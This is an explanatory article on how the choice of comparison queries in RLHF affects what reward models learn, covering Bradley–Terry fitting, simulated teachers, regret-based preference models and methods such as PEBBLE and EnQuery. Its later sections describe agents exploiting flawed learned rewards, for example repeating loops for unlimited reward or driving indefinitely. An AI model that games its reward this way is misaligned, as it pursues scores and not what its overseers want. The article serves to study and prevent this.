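# How query selection shapes what reward models learn from human feedback

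## How do a person's choices between two clips become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total score. In an Atari game, the game score can serve as the reward. For many other tasks, such as scrambling an egg well or giving a helpful answer, nobody can write a suitable reward function, but most people can recognise a good result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. People compare examples of behaviour, developers fit a neural network (the reward model) that gives higher scores to the behaviour people preferred, and the agent then trains on those scores. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and it later became a standard stage in training chatbots.

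People can review only a small fraction of what an agent does, so a person or program has to choose which comparisons to show them. Their choices in those comparisons are the reward model's only evidence about what they want.

### The loop in the 2017 system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system from OpenAI and DeepMind that set the pattern for much later work. The system trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the true reward for their tasks.

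An untrained agent starts out moving more or less at random, and the system records what it observes and does at each step. The system cuts these recordings into segments of 1 to 2 seconds, or 25 steps in the Atari games and 15 to 60 in the robot tasks. Two segments make a query. A rater watches both as short clips and answers that one is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The system fits the reward model to the answers, and the agent trains to maximize the predicted reward. As the agent improves, its behaviour changes, which supplies new segments for further queries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the general scheme as two alternating phases, reward learning and agent training, but in the 2017 system they ran at the same time.

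Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and were given a sentence or two of instructions for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by the centre's height. They were also told to judge only what they saw, so an Atari clip that opens just after the player has died counted as average play, because nothing good or bad happens in it.

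Each robot task took 700 human answers and each Atari game took 5,500, which meant between half an hour and five hours of human time. The raters saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues also taught Hopper to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 answers that they gave themselves in under an hour.

### From answers to scores

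The database stores each answer as the two segments and a pair of weights. If the rater prefers the first segment, the weights are 1 and 0. A tie gives each segment 0.5. When the rater cannot compare the two, the system drops the query.

To learn from these records, the reward model has to predict them. It gives every step a score r̂, and the sum of the scores over a segment σ is the segment's predicted return, R̂(σ). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then turns two returns into a probability that the rater prefers the first:

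$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Suppose the reward model predicts a return of 2 for the first segment and 1 for the second. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, the predicted chance that the rater chooses the first segment is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%.

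Fitting means adjusting the network until such predictions match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. Let μ be the stored weight of the first segment, so that the second has weight 1 − μ, and let p̂ be the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first. The loss is then

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{answers}}\Big[\mu\log\hat p+(1-\mu)\log(1-\hat p)\Big]$$

If the rater chooses the first clip, the example adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. If the rater chooses the second, it adds 1.31, and the correction to the gap between the two returns is also larger, in proportion to 0.73 instead of 0.27. A tie pulls the two returns towards each other. The loss never shows which moment of a clip the rater liked. The network can learn that only from many comparisons, as similar moments appear in clips that won and clips that lost.

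The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. Returns of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the rewards before the agent trains on them. When the difference is large, the formula predicts almost no rater errors. For returns of 12 and 1, it predicts that a rater will choose the clip with the lower return about once in 60,000 answers. People press the wrong key more often than that, so the 2017 system assumes that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

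### Answers in place of clips

For a language model, a query is a prompt with two written answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer.

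The mathematics hardly changes for language models. The Bradley–Terry reward model is still the most common kind, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. That number scores the whole answer, replacing the sum over steps, and the loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, and σ now stands for the logistic function in the formula above. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that if only the last layer learns, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Whatever the answers have in common cancels out, so the comparison carries no information about it.

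InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, got more out of each reading by asking for rankings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ordered between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily. When the developers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together in the same training step. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (That this matches the worked example is a coincidence.)

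### Several reward models at once

A single reward model gives a prediction for every pair, including pairs unlike any a rater has judged. To get some sense of where the predictions are unreliable, Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of three models. Each learns from its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. The agent trains on the average of the three normalised scores.

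The spread between the members' predictions, called the ensemble disagreement, is also useful, and the 2017 system used it to pick queries. Suppose the three predictions are 90%, 50% and 10% for one pair of clips, and all 50% for another. The average is the same, but for the first pair the answers collected so far don't settle which clip the person would prefer, while for the second all three members predict that either choice is equally likely.

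Three separate networks take little compute when each has a couple of small layers. A language model has billions of parameters, so the members of an ensemble usually have to share one model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) attached an ensemble of 100 small output networks to a single language model, which increased its size by well under 5%.

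### Comparisons during training or from a fixed dataset

The 2017 system kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained agent, to give the reward model initial training data. The system requested the rest at a decreasing rate, which had halved after two million frames. This schedule is a compromise between collecting enough comparisons early to make the reward model good enough to train on and saving some for behaviour the agent only learns later.

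The alternative is to collect every comparison first and then train on the fixed set. This is simpler to organise and lets different research groups use the same data. However, the agent's behaviour changes during training, and the fixed set is not updated to reflect this. When Christiano and colleagues took queries only from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

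Asghari and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for language models. In offline RLHF, the starting model writes all the answers before the developers fit the reward model and train the language model. In periodic RLHF, they pause at intervals to refit both models, then collect the next answers from the improved language model. In online RLHF, they update both models slightly after every batch, which for Asghari and colleagues is 64 comparisons. Commercial practice is often close to periodic RLHF. Lambert describes contracts under which a data company delivers weekly batches of human comparisons for about six weeks, on answers from the current family of models. InstructGPT's training cycle could in principle have been repeated indefinitely, but most of its comparisons were of answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

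### Simulated teachers

Much of the evidence about query selection comes from experiments that replace the person with a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries using the task's true reward function. The usual set of six teachers comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of walking and manipulation tasks for simulated robots.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
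| Oracle (perfect) | Always prefers the segment with the higher true return |
| Stoc (random noise) | Draws its answer at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from the true returns |
| Mistake | Finds the perfect answer, then flips it 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both returns are below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the returns differ by less than a threshold |
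| Myopic (short-sighted) | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, then prefers the higher total |

When two segments have true returns of 2 and 1, the Stoc teacher picks the better one 73% of the time. With returns of 20 and 10, it practically always does, so its noise depends on the scale of a task's rewards. The Myopic teacher gives the first step of a 50-step segment about half a percent as much weight as the last. The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of the current agent's average return over the length of a segment, so they rise as the agent improves.

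Lee and colleagues change one thing at a time to isolate its effect, and they concede that none of these teachers may match a real person exactly. The Mistake teacher at least has some support, since human raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). The two learning algorithms in *B-Pref* did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often badly with Mistake and Stoc, so a good result with a perfect teacher is weak evidence of how a method will do with people.

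Researchers use simulated teachers partly because people are slow and expensive. An experimenter who wrote the teacher's reward function can also measure exactly how much true reward the trained agent collects, which isn't possible with a human rater. Recent papers still use simulation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only perfect simulated answers in its main experiments and keeps human ones for an appendix, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the *B-Pref* teachers to a setting with one clip at a time. Language models have no true reward function to consult, so Asghari and colleagues instead use a large reward model that Google trained on real human feedback. They also use that model to evaluate the finished system, so their results measure success according to the model and only indirectly with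 people.

How well simulated answers can stand in for human ones seems to vary by task. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers were between half as efficient as perfect simulated ones and equally efficient, except in Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did better, apparently because their instructions favoured standing upright. In Atari, human answers often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Each human result was a single run, though, while the simulated results were averages of three or five, so small gaps mean little. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with a simulated teacher and 75.5 with people, but a larger drop on one of the walking datasets, from 108.1 to 90.8.

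### Where selection enters the loop

Raters can compare only behaviour that appears in the available clips. If the agent has never stood up, no query can show it standing, however well an algorithm chooses among the clips. Which behaviours appear depends on the agent, how it explores, and whether the clips come from its current behaviour or an old dataset.

Clip length also affects what the reward model learns. Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had people rate clips of Hopper and capped the clips at 200 steps, because 50 were too few to judge the behaviour and much longer clips make reward learning harder. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests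 this is because it is harder to tell which moment in a longer clip led to the preference. But long clips also show combinations of events that may not appear in any other query.

Segment length also determines how many pairs a rater can judge when the number of steps they can watch is fixed. *SP3O* (2026), which trains agents directly on segment preferences without a reward model, analyses this case. If a rater can watch N steps, segments of length L give N/(2L) pairs, so 10,000 steps are enough for 500 pairs of 10-step segments or 100 pairs of 50-step ones. In that analysis, very short segments work badly because raters have a poor sense of where a situation is heading, and long ones work badly because a small sample of pairs is noisy, so the best length is somewhere in between. This choice mostly doesn't arise with language models, because raters normally compare whole answers.

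A thousand segments make almost half a million possible pairs, but a rater will see perhaps a few hundred, so the system has to choose which pairs to show. The 2017 system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which its three reward models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

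## Why can the choice of comparisons change the reward that is learned?

A method for picking queries can do worse than random choice by selecting pairs that give the reward model little information, so the model needs more answers to reach the same result. It can also lead the model to a different result, which more answers of the same kind would never correct.

If two conditions hold, the choice of comparisons affects only how fast the reward is learned. The preference model must be correct, meaning that raters choose with the probabilities it computes from some reward function, and the comparisons must cover every difference that matters for behaviour. For any single pair, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. So if a reward function predicts the true probability for every pair, no other function can fit better, however often each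 pair is shown.

If no reward function matches the raters' choice on every pair, the fitted function is a compromise that gives the most weight to the pairs raters saw most often. If the pairs never differ in some feature, many reward functions fit equally well, and the raters' choices don't determine which one the agent trains on.

### How much one answer tells

Take a robot arm that works near a vase, and suppose a rater cares about two features of a clip: the arm's speed and its distance from the vase. The reward is a weighted sum of the two, and the reward model has to find the weights. Liu and colleagues give the standard measure of how much a query q contributes to this, its Fisher information:

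$$I(q)=p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

Here p is the probability that the rater chooses the first clip, and Δφ lists the differences between the two clips' features. The outer product ΔφΔφᵀ is a table of those differences multiplied together two at a time. If the first clip is 3 units faster and 1 unit closer to the vase, then

$$\Delta\phi=\begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}9&-3\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

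The total information is the sum of the tables for all the queries. With many answers, the variance of the estimated weights is proportional to the inverse of that total.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the rater is equally likely to choose either clip (p = 0.5). It falls to just under 0.05 at p = 0.95 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a predictable answer adds little information about the reward.

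An unpredictable answer can still give almost no information about the weights. Suppose the true weights are 1 for speed and 3 for distance. The pair above then has p = 0.5, because 3 extra units of speed exactly offset 1 unit less of distance. A pair of almost identical clips with Δφ = (0.3, −0.1) also has p = 0.5. But each difference is a tenth as large, so each product in the table is a hundredth as large, and it takes a hundred such answers to give as much information as one answer about the first pair. A moderate error in the weights hardly changes the prediction for two almost identical clips, so the rater's choice between them reveals little about the error.

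Computing p requires the weights that the system is still learning, so a designer has to use the current estimate. With a deep network, the designer also has to approximate the reward model with something simpler near that estimate, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are. Several methods of choosing answer pairs for language models still start from this formula.

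### Features that always move together

Now suppose that in every available clip the arm is either slow and far from the vase or fast and close to it, and each extra unit of speed comes with one unit less of distance. The table below shows three sets of weights a reward model might learn. Clip A has speed 1 and distance 2, and clip B has speed 2 and distance 1. No rater has seen a clip like C, which has speed 2 and distance 2.

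| Weights (speed, distance) | Reward of A (slow, distant) | Reward of B (fast, close) | Reward of C (fast, distant) | Chance of A over B | Chance of C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 7 | 5 | 8 | 88% | 73% |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 88% | 50% |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | −4 | −4 | 88% | 12% |

All three sets of weights fit the raters' answers equally well, because the answers establish only that the weight for distance is 2 higher than the weight for speed. The three sets disagree completely on clip C. An agent trained on the first set will work fast and keep its distance from the vase. An agent trained on the last set will move slowly, and it can go right up to the vase without losing any reward, because distance has a weight of 0.

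More answers about the same kinds of clip don't help, because every Δφ is a multiple of (1, −1). Adding up any number of the resulting tables still gives no information about raising both weights by the same amount. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons can identify only the directions in weight space that affect reward differences.

In practice, the fitting procedure determines which weights are learned. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, moves the weights only along directions in which the compared clips differ. If it starts from (0, 0), it ends at (−1, 1), and if it starts from (1, 1), it ends at (0, 2). So whether the agent avoids speed depends on the starting weights, which the rater did not choose. An ensemble whose members start from different weights would agree about A and B but disagree about C. Picking queries by disagreement could therefore reveal that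 the weight for speed is undetermined, but only if the candidates include a fast, distant clip like C. If they do, a few comparisons of C with A will determine that weight.

The same thing can happen with text. If the more accurate answer in every pair is also the longer one, no number of comparisons will show whether raters prefer accuracy or length.

### Choices that are too predictable

Even answers about every possible pair can leave out information the agent needs. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Bradley Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that can either take a safe action worth 0 or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. Gambling is better on average if the prize is more than 10. A rater who judges by outcomes and never makes a mistake will rank winning above the safe action and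 the safe action above losing. That ranking is the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the answers can't show whether the agent should gamble.

If raters' mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry formula, their frequency would help reveal the size of the prize. In practice this signal is faint. The formula predicts that a rater will choose safety over winning about once in 8,000 answers if the prize is 9 and about once in 60,000 if it is 11, and ordinary slips would hide that difference.

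Knox and his co-authors also tested the problem in simulation, using ten small grid worlds where a risky square gave a reward of either 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, so entering it was worthwhile on average. They generated 3,000 answers from the summed reward of each clip and fitted a reward function to them. The resulting agent never came close to the best possible behaviour, with or without noise in the answers.

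### A constant added to every step

Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal, so the best plan is to take the shortest route. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the agent earns 1 for each step before it reaches the goal, so its best plan is never to reach it.

Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish two reward functions that differ only by a constant c at each step. If both segments have L steps, the constant adds c × L to each return and leaves the difference unchanged. This is harmless in a task where every episode lasts equally long, because every behaviour gains the same total, but it matters when the agent can end an episode.

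Several developers have acknowledged that comparisons do not determine the constant, and they set it by normalising the learned rewards or penalising large ones. The result may not match the constant implied by the rater's own reward. Many developers also make every episode run for a fixed time, as Christiano and colleagues did. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that this practice may be common partly because the usual method performs badly without it, though Knox and his co-authors knew of nobody who had justified it as a remedy.

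A better remedy is to ask about pairs in which one segment ends early, and to count every step after the end as worth 0. If one segment ends after one step and the other runs for three, adding a constant c to the reward for each step adds c to the first segment's total and 3c to the second's, so the constant no longer cancels. The rater's choice then gives information about whether an extra step is good or bad. This assumes that the rater also counts the time after the end as worth nothing. A rater who thinks a robot could start another job once it has finished might value an early end more highly.

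Knox and his co-authors learned how much these pairs matter when they collected answers from people about a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add 1 point and roadblocks subtract 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the episode. Participants learned these values before comparing three-move clips. In the first round of data collection, both vans in a pair always made the same number of moves before any ending.

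From those 1,437 human answers, the usual summed-reward method learned a reward function whose agent scored −12.7, on a scale where 0 is the score of random moves and 1 is the best possible. One would expect about this score from a van that drives around indefinitely and is penalized for every move. The researchers then collected a second round of answers, which included pairs where one segment ended sooner than the other. With all 1,812 answers, the same method produced an agent that scored close to 1. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the score went back to −12.7.

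In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game again, with 500 pairs of clips. In 72 pairs, one van makes three moves while the other reaches the destination or a sheep sooner. The remaining clips consist of three random moves. The researchers taught ten people to judge clips by adding up the rewards, as the reward model assumes people do. They chose the clip with the higher sum in 75.5% of their answers, compared with 53.7% in an untrained group. Yet the summed-reward method often failed to learn a good reward function from the trained group's answers.

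Here the raters followed the preference model fairly well, and the problem was probably the choice of pairs. The summed-reward method needs examples of trips that end early, both at the destination and at a sheep, and the researchers suspected that the 500 pairs didn't contain enough of the right ones. They added 50 pairs in which one van reaches the destination early and the other is still driving after three moves. The method then reached near-optimal behaviour more often, at every dataset size. A program answered the extra pairs using the true reward, so the test shows that they supplied information the original pairs lacked, but not how well people would have answered them.

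### A rater who likes medium speed

If the preference model is wrong, the choice of pairs can reverse what the reward model learns. Suppose a rater likes the arm to move at medium speed, and the true reward for speed v is −(v − 5)²/4. The reward model assumes that reward is proportional to speed, w × v, and learns w.

If every query compares slow clips, say at speeds 2 and 4, with true rewards of −2.25 and −0.25, the rater chooses the faster clip 88% of the time and the fitted weight is w = 1. If every query compares fast clips, at speeds 6 and 8, the rater chooses the slower clip 88% of the time and the fitted weight is w = −1. An agent trained on the first reward moves as fast as it can, and an agent trained on the second stands still, even though the same person answered all the queries consistently.

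A mixture of queries gives something in between. With equal numbers of slow and fast pairs, w is 0, and the reward model predicts that the rater doesn't care about speed at all. With three slow pairs for every fast one, w is about 0.4. Collecting more answers in the same proportions only makes the estimate more precise. (In a system that keeps collecting queries as the agent learns, the agent's rush to top speed would at least produce some fast clips, and the weight would begin to fall.)

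If the reward model also includes the square of the speed, it can represent the true reward, and the choice of comparisons again affects only how quickly it learns. Comparing speed 0 with 2 and speed 2 with 4 would be enough to place the ideal speed at 5, even though no clip reached that speed. This extrapolation works only because the assumed formula has the same form as the true reward.

A neural network can represent almost any reward function of speed, so this mistake is easy to avoid. But training the network still requires an assumption about how a rater turns rewards into choices, and using a larger network doesn't correct that assumption if it is wrong.

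### Judging a clip by its rewards or by its decisions

Researchers usually assume that people choose between two clips by comparing the sums of their rewards. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step on its way to a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both sums are −2, so under this assumption each clip has a 50% chance of being chosen, though most people would surely prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives another case, in which one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because the crash hasn't happened yet.

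The alternative proposed there is that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how much it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that an agent can still collect from situation s onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment σ that starts in situation s₀ and ends in situation s_L is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\big(R(\sigma)+V^*(s_L)\big)$$

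where R(σ) is the sum of the rewards in the segment. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has spent two steps and needs two more to get back to where it was. Putting the negative of the regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the return gives a 98% chance that the rater prefers the first clip.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the regret model bases preferences on the quality of the decision rather than on luck. Buying a losing lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a winning one, but the summed-reward model predicts a strong preference for the winning ticket.

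Knox and his co-authors proved that the regret model avoids the gaps described above. The learned reward function always leads to the same best behaviour as the true one, though this guarantee still requires unlimited answers about every possible pair from raters who follow the model. The answers can now reveal a constant shift in the reward, because adding a constant changes which actions are best and so changes the regrets.

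Regret fits the 1,812 human answers better than summed reward does, though neither model predicts them closely. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. A third model, which fitted separate weights for the value of the starting situation, the rewards in the clip and the value of the final situation, reached 0.55. Its weights suggest that people counted the final situation almost as much as the rewards, and the starting situation about half as much.

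There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of this gap. The researchers chose to include many pairs on which the two models disagree, which makes any difference between them easier to see. They also discarded data from 93 of the 143 participants because they scored badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar pattern with pairs made mostly of random moves. In two control groups that weren't taught either way of judging, the higher sum matched 54% and 55% of the answers, and the lower regret matched 69% and 70%. These groups had only ten and nine people, and several of the same researchers ran both studies in the same game.

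### How the pairs and the question affect the mismatch

The regret and summed-reward models make different predictions only for some pairs of segments. Their predictions can differ most for short clips taken from different places in the middle of a task. If actions have predictable results and both segments start in the same situation and run until the episode ends, the values V* drop out of the comparison and the two models make identical predictions. Someone who shows raters such pairs can therefore use the summed-reward formula even if the raters judge by regret. However, complete episodes take longer to watch and, like other long clips, make reward learning harder.

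The wording of the question also affects people's answers. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the share of answers that matched the higher sum rose from 55% to 65%. Asking which path reflects better decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because people were already judging that way.

The regret model has drawbacks too. Computing regret requires finding the best possible behaviour for each reward function considered during fitting. In the delivery game, where the reward had six weights, the researchers could approximate this by preparing a set of policies in advance, but for complex tasks it remains an open problem. The regret model also seems to perform worse when its assumption is wrong. In 100 simulated grid worlds, each method did best on answers generated by its own assumption. When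 the assumptions didn't match, fitting the summed-reward model to regret-based answers worked better than fitting the regret model to answers based on summed reward.

### What the usual method learns from such raters

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that systems built on summed reward have worked as well as they have. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based only on theory and simulated answers.

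The optimal advantage of an action is 0 if no other action is better. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is the amount of future reward lost by taking the action. The regret of a segment is the negative of the sum of its advantages. Both preference models therefore add up a per-step value over each segment and put the difference between the totals into the same formula. When raters judge by regret, the value that best explains their answers is the advantage, so the network learns an approximation of the advantage and the developers mistake it for a reward.

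With a perfect approximation, this mistake hardly matters. In the example with the goal, a step towards it has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. An agent that maximises the total of these numbers takes the shortest route, as it would with the true reward. It also learns faster, because the advantage of each step already shows whether the action was right, without the agent having to discover what follows. In the simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward. But the advantages depend on where the goal is, so if someone moves it, an agent using the old advantages will still go to the old location.

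Approximation errors cause the problem. The best action in each situation should score exactly 0, but comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the constant added to every score, so the learned scores may all be a little too high. A loop, meaning a series of moves that returns the agent to where it started, may then have a positive total, and the agent can repeat it forever for unlimited reward. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will instead try to end the episode, even in tasks where it should continue.

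Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that used the learned numbers as rewards with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each situation. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the prediction based on the best loop correctly identified the better performer. When the training data included steps after the end of an episode, with their reward fixed at 0, the scores of the best actions moved closer to 0 but did not reach it. On average, the wrong preference model did limited damage in these tasks, but it often left the agent with an arbitrary tendency to prolong episodes or cut them short.

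A conversation with a chatbot usually continues after the answer that a rater judges, but developers commonly treat each answer as a complete task and ignore later turns. If the learned score is a reward for that answer alone, this leaves out the answer's effects on the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, as Knox and colleagues prefer to interpret it, it already includes those effects, so ignoring later turns loses nothing. Comparisons between single answers are equally consistent with both interpretations.

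## Where do the segments shown to raters come from?

In the vase example, no selection rule could have determined the weight for speed, because the pool had no clip of the robot moving fast while far from the vase. Such a clip has to come from the robot moving that way or from a computer generating it.

### Segments from the agent's own history

The simplest source is a recording of the agent's behavior. Each step goes into a replay buffer, a store of past experience. To make a candidate pair, the system picks two random points in the buffer, or in its most recent part, and takes a fixed-length segment from each. The agent has to act anyway to learn, so the clips require no extra data collection.

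Two segments cut this way usually start in different situations. Christiano and colleagues accept this because they don't assume anyone can return the robot to a chosen position, but they note that it makes raters' answers harder to interpret. A rater may prefer one clip of Hopper because the robot moved well, or only because it started upright.

A bigger problem comes early in training, when the agent moves at random and rarely does anything a rater would like. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied a game in which the agent can eat up to three apples. Only about 10 of 500 clips of random movement showed it eating one. When the feedback consisted of simple labels (good, unsafe or neutral), the reward model therefore had only about 10 successes to learn from, and the trained agent could barely eat one apple per episode.

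### Exploring before the first query

One remedy is to make the agent's early behaviour more varied. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a query. During this phase it earns a reward for reaching states unlike those already in the buffer:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$$

Here sᵏ is the k-th nearest stored state. Suppose a state is just the height of the robot's body, the buffer holds heights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and k is 1. Reaching 0.4 earns log 0.1, or −2.3, while reaching 0.9 earns log 0.6, or −0.5, so the agent earns more by standing up. Once it has stood up a few times, the buffer holds similar heights, so the reward falls and the agent moves on to other states. The average of these logarithms estimates, up to a constant, the entropy of the visited states, which measures how widely they are spread.

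After exploring, the system cuts segments from the buffer as before and fits a reward model to the raters' answers. It then rescores every stored step with that model, so the agent can also learn its task from the early exploration.

The exploration phase helped in tests with a simulated teacher. In Quadruped-walk, where a four-legged robot learns to walk from 1,400 of the teacher's answers, the system learned faster and reached a higher final score with the phase than without it, on average over ten runs. The phase also improved an updated version of the 2017 method on two of three locomotion tasks.

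The evidence from human raters is more limited. Lee and colleagues acted as raters themselves and taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. But the two systems differ in much more than exploration, and the backflips were not scored on a common measure, so nobody can tell how much of the reduction is due to better early clips.

### Several agents in the same scene

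Exploration makes the pool more varied, but the two clips in a pair still tend to come from different situations. A language model avoids this problem because it picks words partly at random and can write two different answers to one prompt. But many robot controllers are deterministic, so a robot that starts from the same place takes the same route each time.

de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, get around this by training four controllers, or policies, for a robot that drives past a person. They first train one policy to reach its goal without collisions and make four copies of it. The copies then train for another 25,000 steps with the same reward, but with an extra term in the loss of each policy i:

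$$\mathcal L_i=-c\,\Big(\frac{d}{8}+\frac14\Big)\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2$$

Each a is a policy's command for speed and turning, c is a constant, and d is the distance to the goal in metres. Training lowers the loss, which pushes the commands apart. This push is four times as strong 6 metres from the goal as at the goal, so the routes can spread out at first and still end in the same place. The system discards routes that collide with something or cross themselves, then picks two of the rest at random.

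A rater now compares two routes around the same person and the same obstacles, so any difference between the clips comes from the route. With ordinary segments, one clip may look better only because the robot started further from the person. The variety slightly reduced how often the robot reached the goal, from 94% of attempts with the original policy to 91% with the four varied ones. When the researchers made the policies differ more, the success rate fell quickly.

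In the test, a simulated teacher always preferred the route with the larger minimum distance from the person. The comparison method drew random four-second segments from a single policy. The table gives the minimum distance the robot kept after training, averaged over ten policies. The minimum distance was 1.2 metres before any feedback.

| Source of queries | 15 answers | 60 answers |
|---|---|---|
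| EnQuery | 3.2 m | 2.1 m |
| Random segments | 2.5 m | 2.7 m |

EnQuery did clearly better than random segments with 15 answers, but with 60 it did worse than random segments and worse than it had with 15. The reward models' accuracy, with each model tested on its own kind of pair, followed the same pattern, and random segments were ahead from 18 answers on.

One possible reason is a mismatch like those in the previous section. The teacher judges a route by its closest approach to the person, while the reward model adds up a score for every step, so no reward function fits all the teacher's answers. Training on whole routes may therefore produce a different imperfect fit than training on four-second segments. The routes and segments also differ in length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a shared scene.

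de Heuvel and colleagues expect people to answer more consistently when only the robot's behaviour varies. This seems plausible, but a teacher that never makes mistakes can't test it.

### Plans that the agent considered

Some agents choose their actions by planning. They use a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, to try out many courses of action before taking one. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, turn these imagined trajectories into queries. Their system, MoP-RL, plans each action in four steps:

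1. It draws a batch of random action sequences.
2. It predicts where each sequence leads and scores the result with the reward model, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states.
3. It keeps the best few sequences, called the elites, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them.
4. After several rounds, it carries out the first action of the average elite plan and starts again.

By the last round, the sequences are clustered around a single plan, so two of them would make a poor query, like the almost identical clips in the vase example.

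MoP-RL saves trajectories from every round: rejected ones from the earlier rounds and elites from the last. It does this at one random moment in each episode, so both clips in a pair start from the same state, but that state varies between episodes. The reward model is trained on answers about plans it currently rates highly and plans it has rejected, and the robot doesn't have to carry out either. If the plans it favours are bad, the rater can say so early.

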